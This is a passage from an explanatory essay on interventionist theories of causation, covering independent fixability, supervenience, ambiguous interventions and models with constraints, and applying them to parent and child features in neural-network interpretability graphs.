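| 0 | 1 | none | ? |

If a modeler puts 0 in the last row, the output equals "starts with L", so "uppercase L" is not a cause. If the modeler puts 1 there, the equation is the same as for the forest fire, and "uppercase L" becomes a direct cause, because switching it on while "starts with L" is at 0 changes the output. Both equations give the same output for every word that exists, so no experiment on words could decide between the two graphs.

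They could avoid the dispute by leaving the last row blank and applying Woodward's definition to the other three. This works for one parent and one child, since each can still change at some setting of the other, but it fails when the graph contains the whole family.

Eronen, Yang and Vera Hoffmann-Kolss have argued that variables which violate independent fixability cause problems when they appear in the same model. For mental causes, Eronen would include the mental state and its effect but omit the brain state. Brad Weslake makes independent fixability a condition on causal models in a chapter of *Levels of Explanation* (ed. Robertson and Wilson, 2024). Hoffmann-Kolss defended the strict view in 2014, but her chapter in the same book is more sympathetic to mixed models, which contain both causal and supervenience relations. She thinks the life and social sciences often need them.

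### A detector whose flash has no cause

The philosopher Thomas Kroedel gives an example with a whole family of overlapping variables. Jade comes in two kinds, jadeite and nephrite. A mineral detector flashes at some samples, but nobody knows whether it detects jade in general, only jadeite or only nephrite. One variable records whether a sample is jade, a second whether it is jadeite, a third whether it is nephrite, and a fourth whether the light flashes. Kroedel assumes that no sample is both jadeite and nephrite, which is true if a sample must consist mostly of a mineral to count as made of it.

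Every sample must then be jadeite, nephrite or not jade. To find out whether one of the mineral variables directly causes the flash, an experimenter has to change it while holding the other two fixed.

| Variable to change | Other two variables | Only value left |
|---|---|---|
| Jade | jadeite 1, nephrite 0 | 1 |
| Jade | jadeite 0, nephrite 1 | 1 |
| Jade | jadeite 0, nephrite 0 | 0 |
| Jadeite | jade 1, nephrite 0 | 1 |
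| Jadeite | jade 1, nephrite 1 | 0 |
| Jadeite | jade 0, nephrite 0 | 0 |

The rows for nephrite would look like those for jadeite. Fixing two of the variables always fixes the third, so none of them is a direct cause of the flash. An indirect cause works through a chain of direct causes, and the last of these would have to be a mineral variable. So none of the variables is an indirect cause either, and the flash has no cause in this graph.

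This is absurd, because three samples are enough to find out what the detector responds to.

| Sample | Jade detector | Jadeite detector | Nephrite detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not jade | no flash | no flash | no flash |
| Jadeite | flash | flash | no flash |
| Nephrite | flash | no flash | flash |

The three detectors behave differently, yet all three get the same graph, with no arrow leading to the flash. Defenders of the strict view attribute this to the choice of variables. If jade, jadeite and nephrite are all variables in one graph, the test for a direct cause cannot detect even an obvious difference between the detectors.

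Kroedel's argument also applies to neural networks, though Kroedel does not discuss them. In a network, "starts with L" can take the place of jade, "uppercase L" and "lowercase L" can take the place of the two kinds of jade, and the effect can be the network's output of L. These features have the same pattern of possible combinations as the minerals, so none of them can change while the other two stay fixed. The output therefore has no cause in the graph, even if the network answers L for "London" and "lamp" and never for "dog".

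Without the parent, the test for a direct cause could be run on the two children. Independent fixability would still rule them out, because no initial letter is both uppercase and lowercase, so it is stricter than the test needs. A weaker rule, that each variable must be able to change at some setting of all the others, would reject the family of three but accept the two children on their own.

The argument also treats the three features as concepts, and the latents that carry these labels seldom follow the pattern exactly.

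### Two attempts to keep both levels

Lei Zhong and Kroedel have each tried to keep general and specific variables in one graph while still holding the others fixed. Zhong gives every property its own on/off variable. On Zhong's account, a property causes an effect if the effect is present when an intervention makes the property present, and absent when an intervention makes the property absent. Zhong tests the general property with the specific one held at "absent", and the specific property with the general one held at "present". At these settings, the variable under test can still change.

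For "starts with L" and "uppercase L", this means testing the general feature by comparing "dog" with "lamp", neither of which has an uppercase L, and testing the specific feature by comparing "lamp" with "London", which both start with L. If the effect occurs for "lamp" but not for "dog", the general feature is a cause and the specific one is not, because the effect occurs without it. If the effect occurs for "London" but not for "lamp", only the specific feature is a cause. Because both comparisons use "lamp", the two features can never both be causes, which Zhong accepts. This restriction suits effects that are simply present or absent, but it suits a network's scores less well. A score might be low for "dog", higher for "lamp" and higher again for "London", and it is then natural to say that both features contribute.

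Kroedel objects that the proposal fails once the graph includes the other child, because there are then two variables to hold fixed and the one under test cannot change. Zhong has suggested an exception for cases where only one of the other two properties is actually present, which is to hold that one fixed and let the other vary. On the word "London", a researcher could test "uppercase L" by holding "starts with L" at 1 and letting "lowercase L" change from 0 to 1, which means comparing "London" with "london". This is a sensible experiment, but the exception does not help when all the related properties are present together, as total cholesterol and the two kinds that make it up are in anyone's blood. It also makes the test depend on which properties the actual case has, whereas Woodward's definition allows any setting of the other variables.

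Kroedel (2020), in *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling*, used a different set of variables. He kept an on/off variable for the general property but combined all the specific ones into a single variable with many values. In the letter example, let $G$ be 1 if the word starts with L and 0 otherwise. Let $K$ be "upper" or "lower" according to the case of the initial L, and "none" if the word does not start with L. The value of $K$ fixes the value of $G$, but $G = 1$ leaves two values of $K$ open. Applying Woodward's definition gives these results:

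- $K$ is a direct cause of the output if changing it from "lower" to "upper" changes the output while $G$ stays at 1.
- $G$ is not a direct cause of the output, because it cannot change while $K$ is fixed.
- $G$ passes the test for a direct cause of $K$, since changing $G$ from 1 to 0 changes $K$ to "none". $K$ also passes the test for a direct cause of $G$.

There is now a path from $G$ to $K$ to the output. A test for an indirect cause does not hold the variables along the path fixed, so $G$ can change and the output can change with it. The general feature $G$ is therefore an indirect cause of the output. Kroedel did not want to conclude that $G$ and $K$ cause each other, since the connection between them is not causal. He called that connection mere difference-making, but still accepted a path through it as enough for indirect causation.

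This proposal has a weakness when the specific values all have the same effect. If the network outputs L whether the letter is lowercase or uppercase, then changing $K$ from "lower" to "upper" makes no difference, and $K$ is not a direct cause. That breaks the path from $G$ to the output, so $G$ is not a cause either. The output then has no cause in exactly the situation where "starts with L" would explain it best. Kroedel noticed this difficulty in an example where a headache causes someone to reach for an aspirin, and other brain states that realize a headache would have led to the same movement. He mentioned that one could record the effect in more detail, so that different brain states lead to slightly different movements. This would be easy for a network, because its score for L will almost never be exactly the same for "lamp" and "Lamp". But the general feature would then be in the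 graph only because of a difference that might be too small to matter.

Kroedel himself later raised a more serious objection, which concerns families with three levels. For jade, the third level could be the exact isotopes in the sample. For letters, it could be the exact word, so the graph would contain $G$, $K$ and a variable for the word, whose value fixes the other two.

| Possible link | Held fixed | Can the first variable change? |
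|---|---|---|
| Word to output | $G$ and $K$ | yes, from "London" to "Lima" |
| $K$ to word | $G$ | yes, from "upper" to "lower" |
| $G$ to $K$ | the word | no |
| $G$ to word | $K$ | no |
| $G$ to output | $K$ and the word | no |

If the output differs for some pair of words, such as "London" and "Lima", the word is a direct cause and $K$ is an indirect cause through the word. $G$ has no connections in the graph, and neither would any even more general feature, such as "starts with a consonant". This is a practical concern because of feature splitting, where a larger dictionary can add more specific versions of latents a researcher has already identified.

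A graph with only two levels still fails when two general features share the same specific variable. Kroedel discusses a person who is electrocuted through an aluminium ladder, which is both conductive and opaque. His variable for the ladder's material has four values, which are conductive and opaque (like aluminium), conductive and transparent, non-conductive and opaque (like wood), and non-conductive and transparent (like transparent plastic). If an experimenter holds conductivity and opacity fixed, the material variable can't change, so the material fails the test for being a cause of the electrocution. The same would happen in a graph with "starts with L", "starts with a capital letter" and a variable for the four ways of combining them.

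### One variable for the whole family

A simpler remedy is to leave out $G$ and keep only the many-valued variable $K$. The whole family of features then has one node, so a researcher testing its effect has no related variables to hold fixed. An arrow leads from $K$ to the output if at least one change in $K$ changes the output.

Kroedel considers combining the variables well motivated for jade. Separate on/off variables for the two minerals exclude each other for non-causal reasons, and combining them removes the exclusion. The benefit grows with the size of the family, since ten mutually exclusive child features form 45 incompatible pairs. In his headache example, a model with one variable for all the possible brain states needs four variables, whereas a model with a separate variable for each brain state needs three more variables than there are brain states.

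One drawback is that the arrows carry less information. The graphs of the jade, jadeite and nephrite detectors now all have an arrow from the mineral to the flash. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know what happens at each value, which the table of three samples shows. Likewise, a researcher who draws one node for the L family would have to report the output for "upper", "lower" and "none". That would keep all the information, but a published graph usually has a single number on each edge.

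Merging can also hide how a network is organized, which is what researchers draw feature graphs to find out. Christopher Hitchcock has argued that a causal model should have enough variables to represent the essential structure of a case. Kroedel takes this to count against leaving out any of the three cholesterol variables, or any level of a three-level family. Suppose one component of a network names a word's first letter and another decides whether to capitalize the answer. The first responds to whether the word starts with L, and the second to whether its first letter is a capital. If the graph has a single node for the L family, it has an arrow from that node to each component but doesn't show that the components respond to different things.

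Zhong objects that such a variable does not correspond to a genuine property. Kroedel considers a related worry, that the values of one variable ought to represent versions of the same event. Upper and lower case seem to meet this standard, since "London" and "london" are easily seen as versions of one word. It is less clear what "Reuters" and "CNN" would be versions of, except names of news organizations. These doubts seem less pressing for a network, where a researcher can compare the effects of any two values without first deciding whether they are versions of one event.

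A bigger problem is that a variable has only one value at a time, while several latents in a family may fire together, as the fragments of a letter feature often do. A family variable would need a separate value for every set of latents that can fire, up to 1,024 for ten latents. Its value could instead be a list of coefficients. Kroedel considered a similar variable for cholesterol, with pairs of numbers as values, and remarked that it would be unusual. It would be less unusual in interpretability research, where people already group related latents into a single "supernode" to make graphs readable.

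It is also unclear where one family ends and another begins. "London" starts with L, starts with a capital letter and names a city. Any two of these facts can vary independently, but each depends on the exact word. If the graph includes specific words, the strict view requires all three facts to go into the same variable as the words. Many other facts about spelling and meaning would have to go there too, until the variable just recorded which word the network had read. That variable would satisfy independent fixability, but an arrow from it to the output would show only that the output depends on the word.

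### Leaving variables out

The other remedy is to include only one level of the family, as Eronen does for mental causes. This keeps the graph simple, but the choice of level can affect which variables seem to be causes. In the ladder example, if the modeler omits the material, she can test conductivity and opacity separately, because all four combinations are possible. She correctly finds that conductivity affects the electrocution when opacity is fixed, and that opacity has no effect when conductivity is fixed. But if she omits conductivity as well, she can no longer hold it fixed, and opacity looks like a cause. Kroedel points out that the electrocution still depends on opacity, because if the ladder had been transparent, it would probably have been made of plastic, which doesn't conduct. A feature graph that omits latents to avoid overlap could similarly attribute a missing latent's effect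 to a remaining one.

Hoffmann-Kolss has shown that omitting a variable from the graph does not remove the original problem. Woodward's definition requires that an intervention not be correlated with any other cause of the effect, including causes outside the graph. Changing whether a word starts with L also changes which word it is, and the exact word may affect the output in other ways. That correlation remains even if the graph leaves the word out. If the definition rules out such a change, nobody can intervene on "starts with L" at all.

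Weslake limits which other causes an intervention must be independent of. Another cause counts only if some proper causal model could contain it along with the cause and effect under study, and a proper model must satisfy independent fixability. No proper model can contain both "starts with L" and the exact word, so an intervention on "starts with L" need not be independent of the word. In her chapter in Robertson and Wilson's collection, Hoffmann-Kolss judges this technically better than the usual response, Woodward's own, which exempts lower-level variables from having to stay fixed. But she points out that Weslake's solution depends on distinguishing two kinds of impossibility.

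Her example is a pendulum, whose period $T$ depends on its length $\ell$ according to the formula

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\ell/g},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With $g$ given, the laws of physics rule out every combination of length and period except those that fit the formula. If independent fixability excluded variables connected by such laws, length and period could not share a model, and length could not be a cause of the period. The requirement must therefore concern only combinations that would be impossible whatever the laws of nature were. Philosophers who doubt that there is a difference between these two kinds of impossibility can't use Weslake's solution.

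A network's weights are like the laws in this example. In an undisturbed run, the activation vector at one layer determines the vector at the next, so only certain pairs of vectors occur. But a researcher can overwrite the later vector and leave the earlier one unchanged. The resulting pair is possible in the sense that the strict view requires, even though the network would not produce it on its own. The dependence between layers therefore doesn't violate independent fixability. If it did, no graph could contain latents from successive layers.

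Artificial variables cause problems even when possibility is carefully defined. Hoffmann-Kolss (2023), in *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism?*, describes a person who gets headaches and is also allergic to apples. A researcher wants to know whether the headaches cause the person's rash, and intervenes by giving a painkiller. Suppose a variable $D$ is 1 if the person eats apples or has not taken a painkiller, and 0 otherwise. $D$ is a cause of the rash, because if the person has taken a painkiller and eaten no apples, drinking apple juice changes $D$ from 0 to 1 and brings on the rash. But $D$ also depends on the painkiller by definition, so the painkiller is correlated with another cause of the rash, and giving it is not an intervention on the headache. A similar variable can be defined for any other treatment, so no intervention on the headache is possible.

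If we instead exempt such correlations and hold $D$ fixed, we make a different mistake. To keep $D$ at 1 after taking the painkiller, the person has to eat something containing apples. The rash then appears as the headache goes away, so the headache seems to affect the rash even though it doesn't.

Hoffmann-Kolss proposes excluding variables that combine causal powers (capacities to bring about certain effects) that are too different. Her proposal still allows some variables defined with "or", such as "eats apples or apple products", because the same substances cause the rash in both cases. A parent feature such as "starts with L" is likewise equivalent to "uppercase L or lowercase L". If both forms of the letter affect a network in much the same way, the parent resembles the variable for apples. The broad latents of the least sparse dictionaries, which fire on words beginning with several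 different letters, would be harder to defend. On this approach, whether a general feature belongs in a graph depends on what its subcases do in the network, which can't be read off the list of forbidden combinations.

### Which features can be cause and effect

Hoffmann-Kolss has also proposed a criterion for when two variables are distinct enough for one to cause the other. A supervenience base for a variable is a set of variables whose values together fix its value, and the base is minimal if every member is needed. Under the criterion, one variable can cause another only if their minimal supervenience bases do not overlap. For example, a room's temperature and whether the room is below freezing are both fixed by the temperature, so neither can cause the other.

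The criterion needs a restriction on what can belong to a base. For any two variables $X$ and $Y$, we can define a third whose value is the pair $(X, Y)$. This variable alone fixes both $X$ and $Y$, so any two variables would share a minimal base, and no variable could cause another. Hoffmann-Kolss therefore requires the variables in a base to be comparatively natural, which is meant to exclude artificial combinations of unrelated facts. Philosophers disagree about how to measure naturalness, and some doubt that it is objective.

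When applied to concepts, Hoffmann-Kolss's criterion gives the right result for parent and child features. The first character of a word determines both whether it starts with L and whether it starts with an uppercase L, so neither feature can cause the other. The criterion therefore rules out an arrow between them, which even opponents of the strict view have no reason to want. It leaves open whether both features can cause the network's output, and hence whether both can be in the graph. Hoffmann-Kolss says she is neutral about whether variables that violate independent fixability can share a model.

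The result is less clear for two latents computed from the same activation vector $x$. The encoder calculates each coefficient from $w_i \cdot x$, where $w_i$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$. This number depends on every entry of $x$ that has a nonzero weight in $w_i$, which in a trained autoencoder is usually all of them. If the entries are the natural variables, any two latents in the dictionary have the same minimal base, even if one responds to the letter L and the other to French text. The criterion then rules out every arrow between latents in the same dictionary. This is harmless, because those latents do not act on one another. But the criterion would be far too strict as a rule about which latents can share a graph, since it would allow only one latent per layer.

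However, the entries of $x$ may not be the natural choice, since single entries rarely match a recognizable concept. One could instead use the number $w_i \cdot x$ as the base for latent $i$. Two latents with different encoder directions would then have different bases, and the criterion would permit an arrow between them even if they were parent and child. The criterion therefore excludes either all arrows within a dictionary or none, depending on which quantities count as natural, so it does not single out the latents whose concepts overlap.

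Whether latents in successive layers can share a causal graph depends on what kind of thing a network is. If it is a physical process, the two latents depend on numbers that the computer stores at different stages. A researcher can overwrite the later numbers without changing the earlier ones, so the earlier numbers do not fix the later ones with the kind of necessity that supervenience requires. The latents' minimal supervenience bases therefore do not overlap, and the earlier latent can cause the later one.

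But people also describe a network as a mathematical function. Hoffmann-Kolss's chapter in Robertson and Wilson defines supervenience so that a variable supervenes on any variable it is a mathematical function of. If the later vector is by definition a function of the earlier one, then both latents supervene on the earlier vector, and the criterion rules out every arrow from one layer to the next, which is far too much. It seems more reasonable to say that causal claims about networks are about the running process, which researchers can interrupt, and that the function only describes what the process does when nobody interferes.

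The criterion also excludes too much if the nodes in different layers stand for facts about the text. An early-layer latent and a later-layer latent may both have the label "starts with L". Both then stand for the same fact about the word, so one cannot cause the other. Different facts about the same word cannot cause each other either, because the word itself determines all of them. If an early latent for "starts with a capital letter" helps to activate a later latent for "names a city", the graph should have an arrow between them, even though a word's capital letter does not cause it to name a city.

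To keep such arrows, defenders of the strict view have to treat nodes as states of the network, which are separate even when they represent the same word. This weakens their case against overlapping features, because a network might be able to represent "short" without representing an initial S, even though no word can be "short" without starting with S.

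## The view that they may share one if the rules for intervening change

Other philosophers keep general and specific variables in one graph and change the rules for testing them. They were responding to an argument that, under Woodward's original rules, a higher-level variable can never cause anything that its lower-level basis also causes. On this argument, if mental states supervene on brain states, no decision could cause a bodily movement. Similarly, the variable "starts with L" could never cause a network to output L, because the exact word also affects the output.

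### Why the original rules leave higher-level variables without effects

The argument comes from the philosopher Michael Baumgartner's *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*. It relies on one part of Woodward's definition of an intervention, which requires that an intervention on X with respect to an effect Y be statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by a route that bypasses X.

Suppose M is a decision, P is the brain state on which it supervenes, and B is a bodily movement. Baumgartner reasons as follows:

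1. M supervenes on P but is not identical to it.
2. P causes B.
3. Supervenience is not causation, so P affects B by a route that bypasses M.
4. An intervention on M with respect to B must therefore be independent of P.
5. M cannot change unless P changes, so nothing that changes M is independent of P.
6. No intervention on M with respect to B is possible, so M does not cause B.

Leaving P out of the graph makes no difference, because the condition also covers causes outside it.

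Older arguments of this kind, such as Jaegwon Kim's, assumed that the brain state is sufficient for the movement and that movements do not regularly have two sufficient causes. Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, points out that the new argument needs neither assumption, only that the brain state is one of the movement's causes. This makes the argument easier to apply to networks, where a specific feature usually influences an output without determining it.

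Baumgartner thinks scientific investigation should settle whether decisions have effects, so a theory that rules out such effects in advance is probably mistaken somewhere. Either the rules for intervening are too strict, or M and P are the same property.

### Woodward's amended rule

One simple repair is to require that interventions be independent only of other causes in the graph. The researcher could then omit P and test M, but the weaker rule would also allow ordinary mistakes about causes. Suppose a technician turns a barometer's dial whenever another instrument shows that air pressure is falling. If the graph omits air pressure, the technician's action seems independent of every other cause of storms, and turning the dial seems to cause them.

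Woodward proposed a narrower exception in 2011. When testing a higher-level variable, the experimenter should let its supervenience base change along with it, but should still hold ordinary causes fixed. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, turned the proposal into two definitions:

- An intervention on X with respect to Y must still change X and override its usual causes. However, it may reach Y either through X or through a variable related to X by supervenience or definition. It may also be correlated with causes of Y that lie on those routes, though not with any others.
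- X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if and only if some intervention of this kind on X changes Y or its probabilities while the experimenter holds the other variables in the set fixed. Variables related to X or Y by supervenience or definition are exempt and may change.

Neither philosopher discusses network features, but the amended rule is easy to apply to them. To test "starts with L", a researcher can change "dog" to "lamp" and let "lowercase L" change too. If the graph also has a node for "names an animal", the researcher should hold that node fixed by comparing "dog" with "lion" instead, because starting with L doesn't determine whether a word names an animal.

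To test "uppercase L", the researcher holds "lowercase L" at 0 but lets "starts with L" change, since its definition involves both forms of the letter. The researcher then compares "dog" with "London". The table shows the results for three possible networks: one that outputs L for either form of the letter, one that does so only for uppercase, and one that does so only for lowercase.

| Variable under test | Words compared | Either form | Only uppercase | Only lowercase |
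|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with L | "dog" with "lamp" or "London" | cause | cause | cause |
| Uppercase L | "dog" with "London" | cause | cause | not a cause |
| Lowercase L | "dog" with "lamp" | cause | not a cause | cause |

Each network now gets a different graph. Under the original rules all three would have had the same graph with no arrows, like the jade detectors.

This result depends on how we read "related by definition". "Uppercase L" could be defined as "starts with L, but not in lowercase". If that means neither form has to be held fixed while the other is tested, a researcher could test either one by changing "lamp" to "London". Each of the three networks responds differently to some pair of words where only one has a lowercase L, so "lowercase L" would be a cause in all of them. The same is true of "uppercase L". The three graphs would again be identical, but with every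 possible arrow.

The amended rule also needs a separate condition to prevent arrows within a family. Changing "starts with L" from 0 to 1 always changes one of its children, so the rule, read literally, makes the parent a cause of its children. Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* prevents this by requiring that a cause and its effect be independently fixable. In his example, the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane and the activity of its ion channels meet this condition. Although the channels are part of the membrane, experimenters can use a voltage clamp to set the voltage whatever the channels are doing. But nothing could make a word start with an uppercase L without making it start with L. The parent and child can therefore both have arrows to the output, but not to each other.

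The parent's arrows also follow the children's. Suppose the children affect the output only through a latent T in the next layer. T is an ordinary intermediate cause, so a researcher testing for a direct effect on the output has to hold it fixed, and neither the parent nor the children will show one. The parent does have a direct effect on T. If the researcher adds a node between the children and T, the parent's arrow moves to that node. Baumgartner shows that this holds in general: a higher-level variable directly affects the first effect outside its basis, and from there on the two share one causal path. This gives mental states less independence than some philosophers want. In a feature graph, it means that the children's arrows already include every route through the network that the parent's arrows show.

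### Whether an experiment could detect an idle parent

Baumgartner's main objection to the amended rule is that it draws an arrow from the higher-level variable, M, without evidence that M causes anything. Whenever an intervention on M changes B, P has changed too, so the change in B might be due to both M and P or to P alone. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities only by changing M while P stays the same, and supervenience makes that impossible. The amended rule nevertheless always counts M as a cause, which Baumgartner says excludes the second possibility "by fiat".

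The same problem arises for a parent feature. Let $G$, $U$ and $W$ be 1 when a word starts with L, with an uppercase L and with a lowercase L, respectively, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network's score for the answer L rises by 2 for any L word. We could write its equation, for any number $a$, as

$$\text{score} = aG + (2 - a)(U + W).$$

If $a = 0$, the parent contributes nothing and the children do all the work. If $a = 2$, the parent does all the work. But $G = U + W$ for every word, so the equation always reduces to

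$$\text{score} = 2(U + W).$$

No experiment on words can reveal the value of $a$.

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, who defend higher-level causes, think it is a mistake to look for the parent's separate contribution. In their view, M can cause B without adding anything to the effect of P, the basis of M. They consider an experiment to measure M's addition both impossible and irrelevant. They recommend holding fixed the common causes of M and B, but not P.

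Baumgartner replies that, with two ordinary variables, we could not attribute the result to M if a second possible cause of B changed every time we changed M. Shapiro and Sober therefore need to explain why supervenience removes the risk of confounding, and Baumgartner considers the usual reasons inadequate. One is an analogy with total cholesterol, which is the sum of two kinds. Nobody thinks we should hold both kinds fixed while testing the total. Another, from Stephen Yablo, involves a pigeon that pecks at red things. A scarlet object will make it peck, but we need not hold scarlet fixed while testing red. A third is an analogy with drug trials, in which researchers test a drug without trying to hold its chemistry fixed.

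According to Baumgartner, the higher-level variable in all three cases is nothing over and above the lower-level ones. Total cholesterol is just a sum, and a drug cures a disease through its chemistry. Letting the lower-level variables change is harmless because they do not compete with the higher-level one. The analogies do not help philosophers who say that mental states have causal powers their physical bases lack, because the mental and physical causes could then compete.

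This distinction weakens the objection for feature graphs. If the nodes are concepts, "starts with L" is like total cholesterol, because it just means having an L of either form. So there is no hidden fact about how much the parent contributes, and different values of $a$ are different ways of writing the same equation. If the nodes are latents, the parent latent has its own decoder direction, which may or may not affect the output. But latents do not supervene on one another in the way their labels might suggest, so a researcher can test whether the parent latent is idle by changing it while holding the child latents fixed, as the amended rule requires.

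Woodward answers that a graph with an arrow from M to B and a graph without one represent the same causal structure, because interventionism allows no causal difference without some difference in what interventions would do. Baumgartner accepts that this position is consistent but notes that it makes the arrow a drawing convention, and one could just as well adopt the opposite convention of always drawing as few arrows as possible. Experiments then could not show that mental states have effects of their own. This loss matters less to researchers who draw feature graphs, but on Woodward's view an arrow from a parent concept is not evidence that the network represents that concept separately.

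*Exclusion Excluded* (Weslake 2024) avoids the choice by using several graphs. It defines one variable as a cause of another if it is a cause in at least one acceptable model. A graph with only the parent and the output can therefore show that the parent is a cause, and a graph with only the children and the output can show that the children are causes. The two graphs are compatible, but adding their effects together would count the same influence twice. In the network above, the parent's effect of 2 is the same 2 that appears in the graph of the children.

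### When the effect depends on how the parent changes

The amended rule requires only that some intervention on the parent change the output, so "starts with L" counts as a cause even in the network that responds only to uppercase. That is true in a sense, but misleading, because changing "dog" to "lamp" does nothing in that network. Under Woodward's stricter requirement, which deals with such cases, a higher-level variable causes an effect only if setting it to a given value has the same effect, or the same probabilities of effects, however the lower-level variables bring that value about. He allows rare exceptions.

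Temperature meets this requirement. Enormously many arrangements of a gas's molecules give the same temperature, and at a given volume almost all of them produce practically the same pressure. "Starts with L" meets the requirement in the network that answers L for either form of the letter, but not in the two networks that respond to only one form. Experiments on words can settle whether a feature meets the requirement, though not whether a parent is idle.

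Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, had already studied what happens when the requirement fails. They call an intervention ambiguous if setting a variable to a value does not determine the values of the underlying variables that produce the effect. Their example is total cholesterol, which depends on both low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which prevents it. They made up the following probabilities.

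| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

In their example, 20 percent of people have high HDL and, independently, 40 percent have high LDL, which makes the overall probability of heart disease about 0.48. An intervention that sets everyone's total cholesterol to medium could lower the probability to 0.1 by making HDL high and LDL low, or raise it to 0.8 by doing the reverse. Observing people with medium cholesterol would not determine the intervention's effect either. About 61 percent of them have heart disease, which reflects how common the two combinations of HDL and LDL are.

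Spirtes and Scheines list several ways to answer the question of how medium cholesterol affects the risk. A researcher could report the whole range of possible effects, assign probabilities to the ways of bringing about the change, say that the information given does not determine an answer, or report one possible effect as if it were the only one. They call the last option misleading, and it is what a randomized trial would produce. A trial of one drug might find a probability of 0.1, and its results would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol would lead to 0.8.

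Whether an intervention is ambiguous also depends on the outcome. In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease is 0.3 for both ways of having medium cholesterol, so setting total cholesterol to medium has a determinate effect on heart disease. But HDL also causes a different disease, with probability 0.9 when it is high and 0.2 when it is low, so the same intervention is still ambiguous for that disease.

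Allowing for ambiguous interventions makes it harder to learn causes from data. Spirtes and Scheines considered a researcher who measures total cholesterol, heart disease and two other diseases, each caused by a different kind of cholesterol. There are 12 questions about whether changing one of these variables affects another. In the first version of the example, a reliable method can answer six of them on the assumption that all interventions are unambiguous, but only two without that assumption.

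### A feature whose effect can be positive or negative

Feature graphs can run into the same problem. Suppose a network has to complete a word list, and the output is its score for a capital L. An uppercase L in the prompt raises this score by 2 and a lowercase L lowers it by 1:

$$\text{score} = 2U - W.$$

A word that starts with some other letter leaves the score at 0. Changing "dog" into an L word therefore has two possible effects.

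| Change | Child that changes | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" to "London" | uppercase L, from 0 to 1 | +2 |
| "dog" to "lamp" | lowercase L, from 0 to 1 | −1 |

Under the amended rule, the parent feature "starts with L" is a cause of the score, since either change is enough. But the arrow has no single effect size, and even the sign is uncertain. Under Woodward's stricter requirement, it is not a cause of this output.

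A researcher might report an average. If a fraction $q$ of the L words in a dataset have an uppercase L, the average effect of turning the parent on is

$$2q - (1 - q) = 3q - 1.$$

The average is 1.7 in a list of city names where $q$ is 0.9, and −0.7 in ordinary prose where $q$ is 0.1. If exactly a third of the words are uppercase, the average is 0, and an analyst who discards small effects would delete the arrow. All three figures are correct, but each depends on the dataset as well as the network.

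Turning the parent off is unambiguous in this graph, because the only way to do it is to set both children to 0. This lowers the score by 2 if the original word is "London" and raises it by 1 if the word is "lamp". Experiments that remove a general feature can therefore give a definite answer for each prompt, while experiments that add one cannot. Averaging over prompts would still mix the two effects.

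The ambiguity would disappear if the output were instead the combined score for L in either form, and both children raised that score by 2. In a real network the two effects would seldom be exactly equal, so an analyst would also have to say how small a difference can be ignored.

### Models that include the constraint

The amended rule changes what experimenters hold fixed, but it does not represent the overlap between variables in the model. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock 2023) adds that overlap to the model. Its framework still rules out the combinations of values that Halpern and Hitchcock had earlier called meaningless, but modelers no longer have to keep overlapping variables out of the same model.

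Beckers and colleagues add one component to the usual variables and equations, the set $\mathcal{C}$ of allowed combinations of values. For cholesterol, if we ignore a less common kind, $\mathcal{C}$ contains every combination for which

$$\text{HDL} + \text{LDL} = \text{TOTAL}.$$

A standard model lets someone set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, although the two parts add up to 190. In a model with constraints, the result of an intervention is any combination that belongs to $\mathcal{C}$ and satisfies the equations of the variables that were not set. No such combination exists here. The framework still allows the intervention, but every statement about what would happen under it is trivially true, so the model provides no information about its effects.

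A constraint can be an equation, but it can also require that one variable never exceed another, or that two variables always have the same sign. Variables whose values follow from a constraint do not need their own equations. In the cholesterol model, for example, diet determines HDL and LDL, and adding them gives the total.

This arrangement creates a difficulty, which Beckers and colleagues illustrate with temperature. Suppose the weather fixes the temperature at 35°C, and a vulnerable patient will suffer heatstroke at 40°C or above. The model also includes the temperature in Fahrenheit, linked by the constraint

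$$F = 1.8\,C + 32.$$

The Fahrenheit value is therefore 95. We would expect setting it to 104 to cause heatstroke, since 104°F is 40°C. But the equation for the Celsius value still fixes it at 35, and no temperature is both 35°C and 104°F, so the intervention has no solution.

Beckers and colleagues therefore add an operation, written $disc(C)$, that disconnects a variable $C$ from its equation, so that only the constraints limit its value. If we disconnect $C$ and set $F$ to 104, the constraint makes $C$ equal to 40, and the patient suffers heatstroke. Disconnecting a variable amounts to trying every value it could have and keeping those that fit the constraints and the remaining equations.

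When a total has several parts, the choice of which part to disconnect matters. If LDL is 120 and HDL is 70, someone could raise the total from 190 to 210 in three ways:

- Disconnecting LDL raises it to 140 and leaves HDL at 70, which is bad for the arteries.
- Disconnecting HDL raises it to 90 and leaves LDL at 120, which is good for them.
- Disconnecting both allows any two values that add up to 210, which makes the intervention ambiguous in Spirtes and Scheines's sense.

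The same operation can distinguish different ways of changing a point's horizontal position on a plane. Sliding the point sideways keeps its vertical position constant, moving it along the line that joins it to the origin keeps its angle constant, and rotating it around the origin keeps its distance from the origin constant. The modeler chooses one of these movements by disconnecting the quantities that should change.

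### Parent and child constraints

Beckers and colleagues do not discuss network features, but their framework suits them well. For one parent $G$ and one child $U$, the constraint is simply $U \leq G$. This allows an L word without an uppercase L but forbids the reverse. For the whole family, the allowed combinations of $(G, U, W)$ are

$$\mathcal{C} = \{(0,0,0),\ (1,1,0),\ (1,0,1)\}.$$

The word that the network reads determines $U$ and $W$ through their equations. $G$ has no equation, because the constraint fixes it once $U$ and $W$ have values. The equation for the score is again $2U - W$. The model then gives these results for interventions on the parent:

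| Original word | Parent set to | Disconnected | Resulting children | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 1 | neither child | no solution | none |
| "dog" | 1 | uppercase L | uppercase 1, lowercase 0 | 2 |
| "dog" | 1 | lowercase L | uppercase 0, lowercase 1 | −1 |
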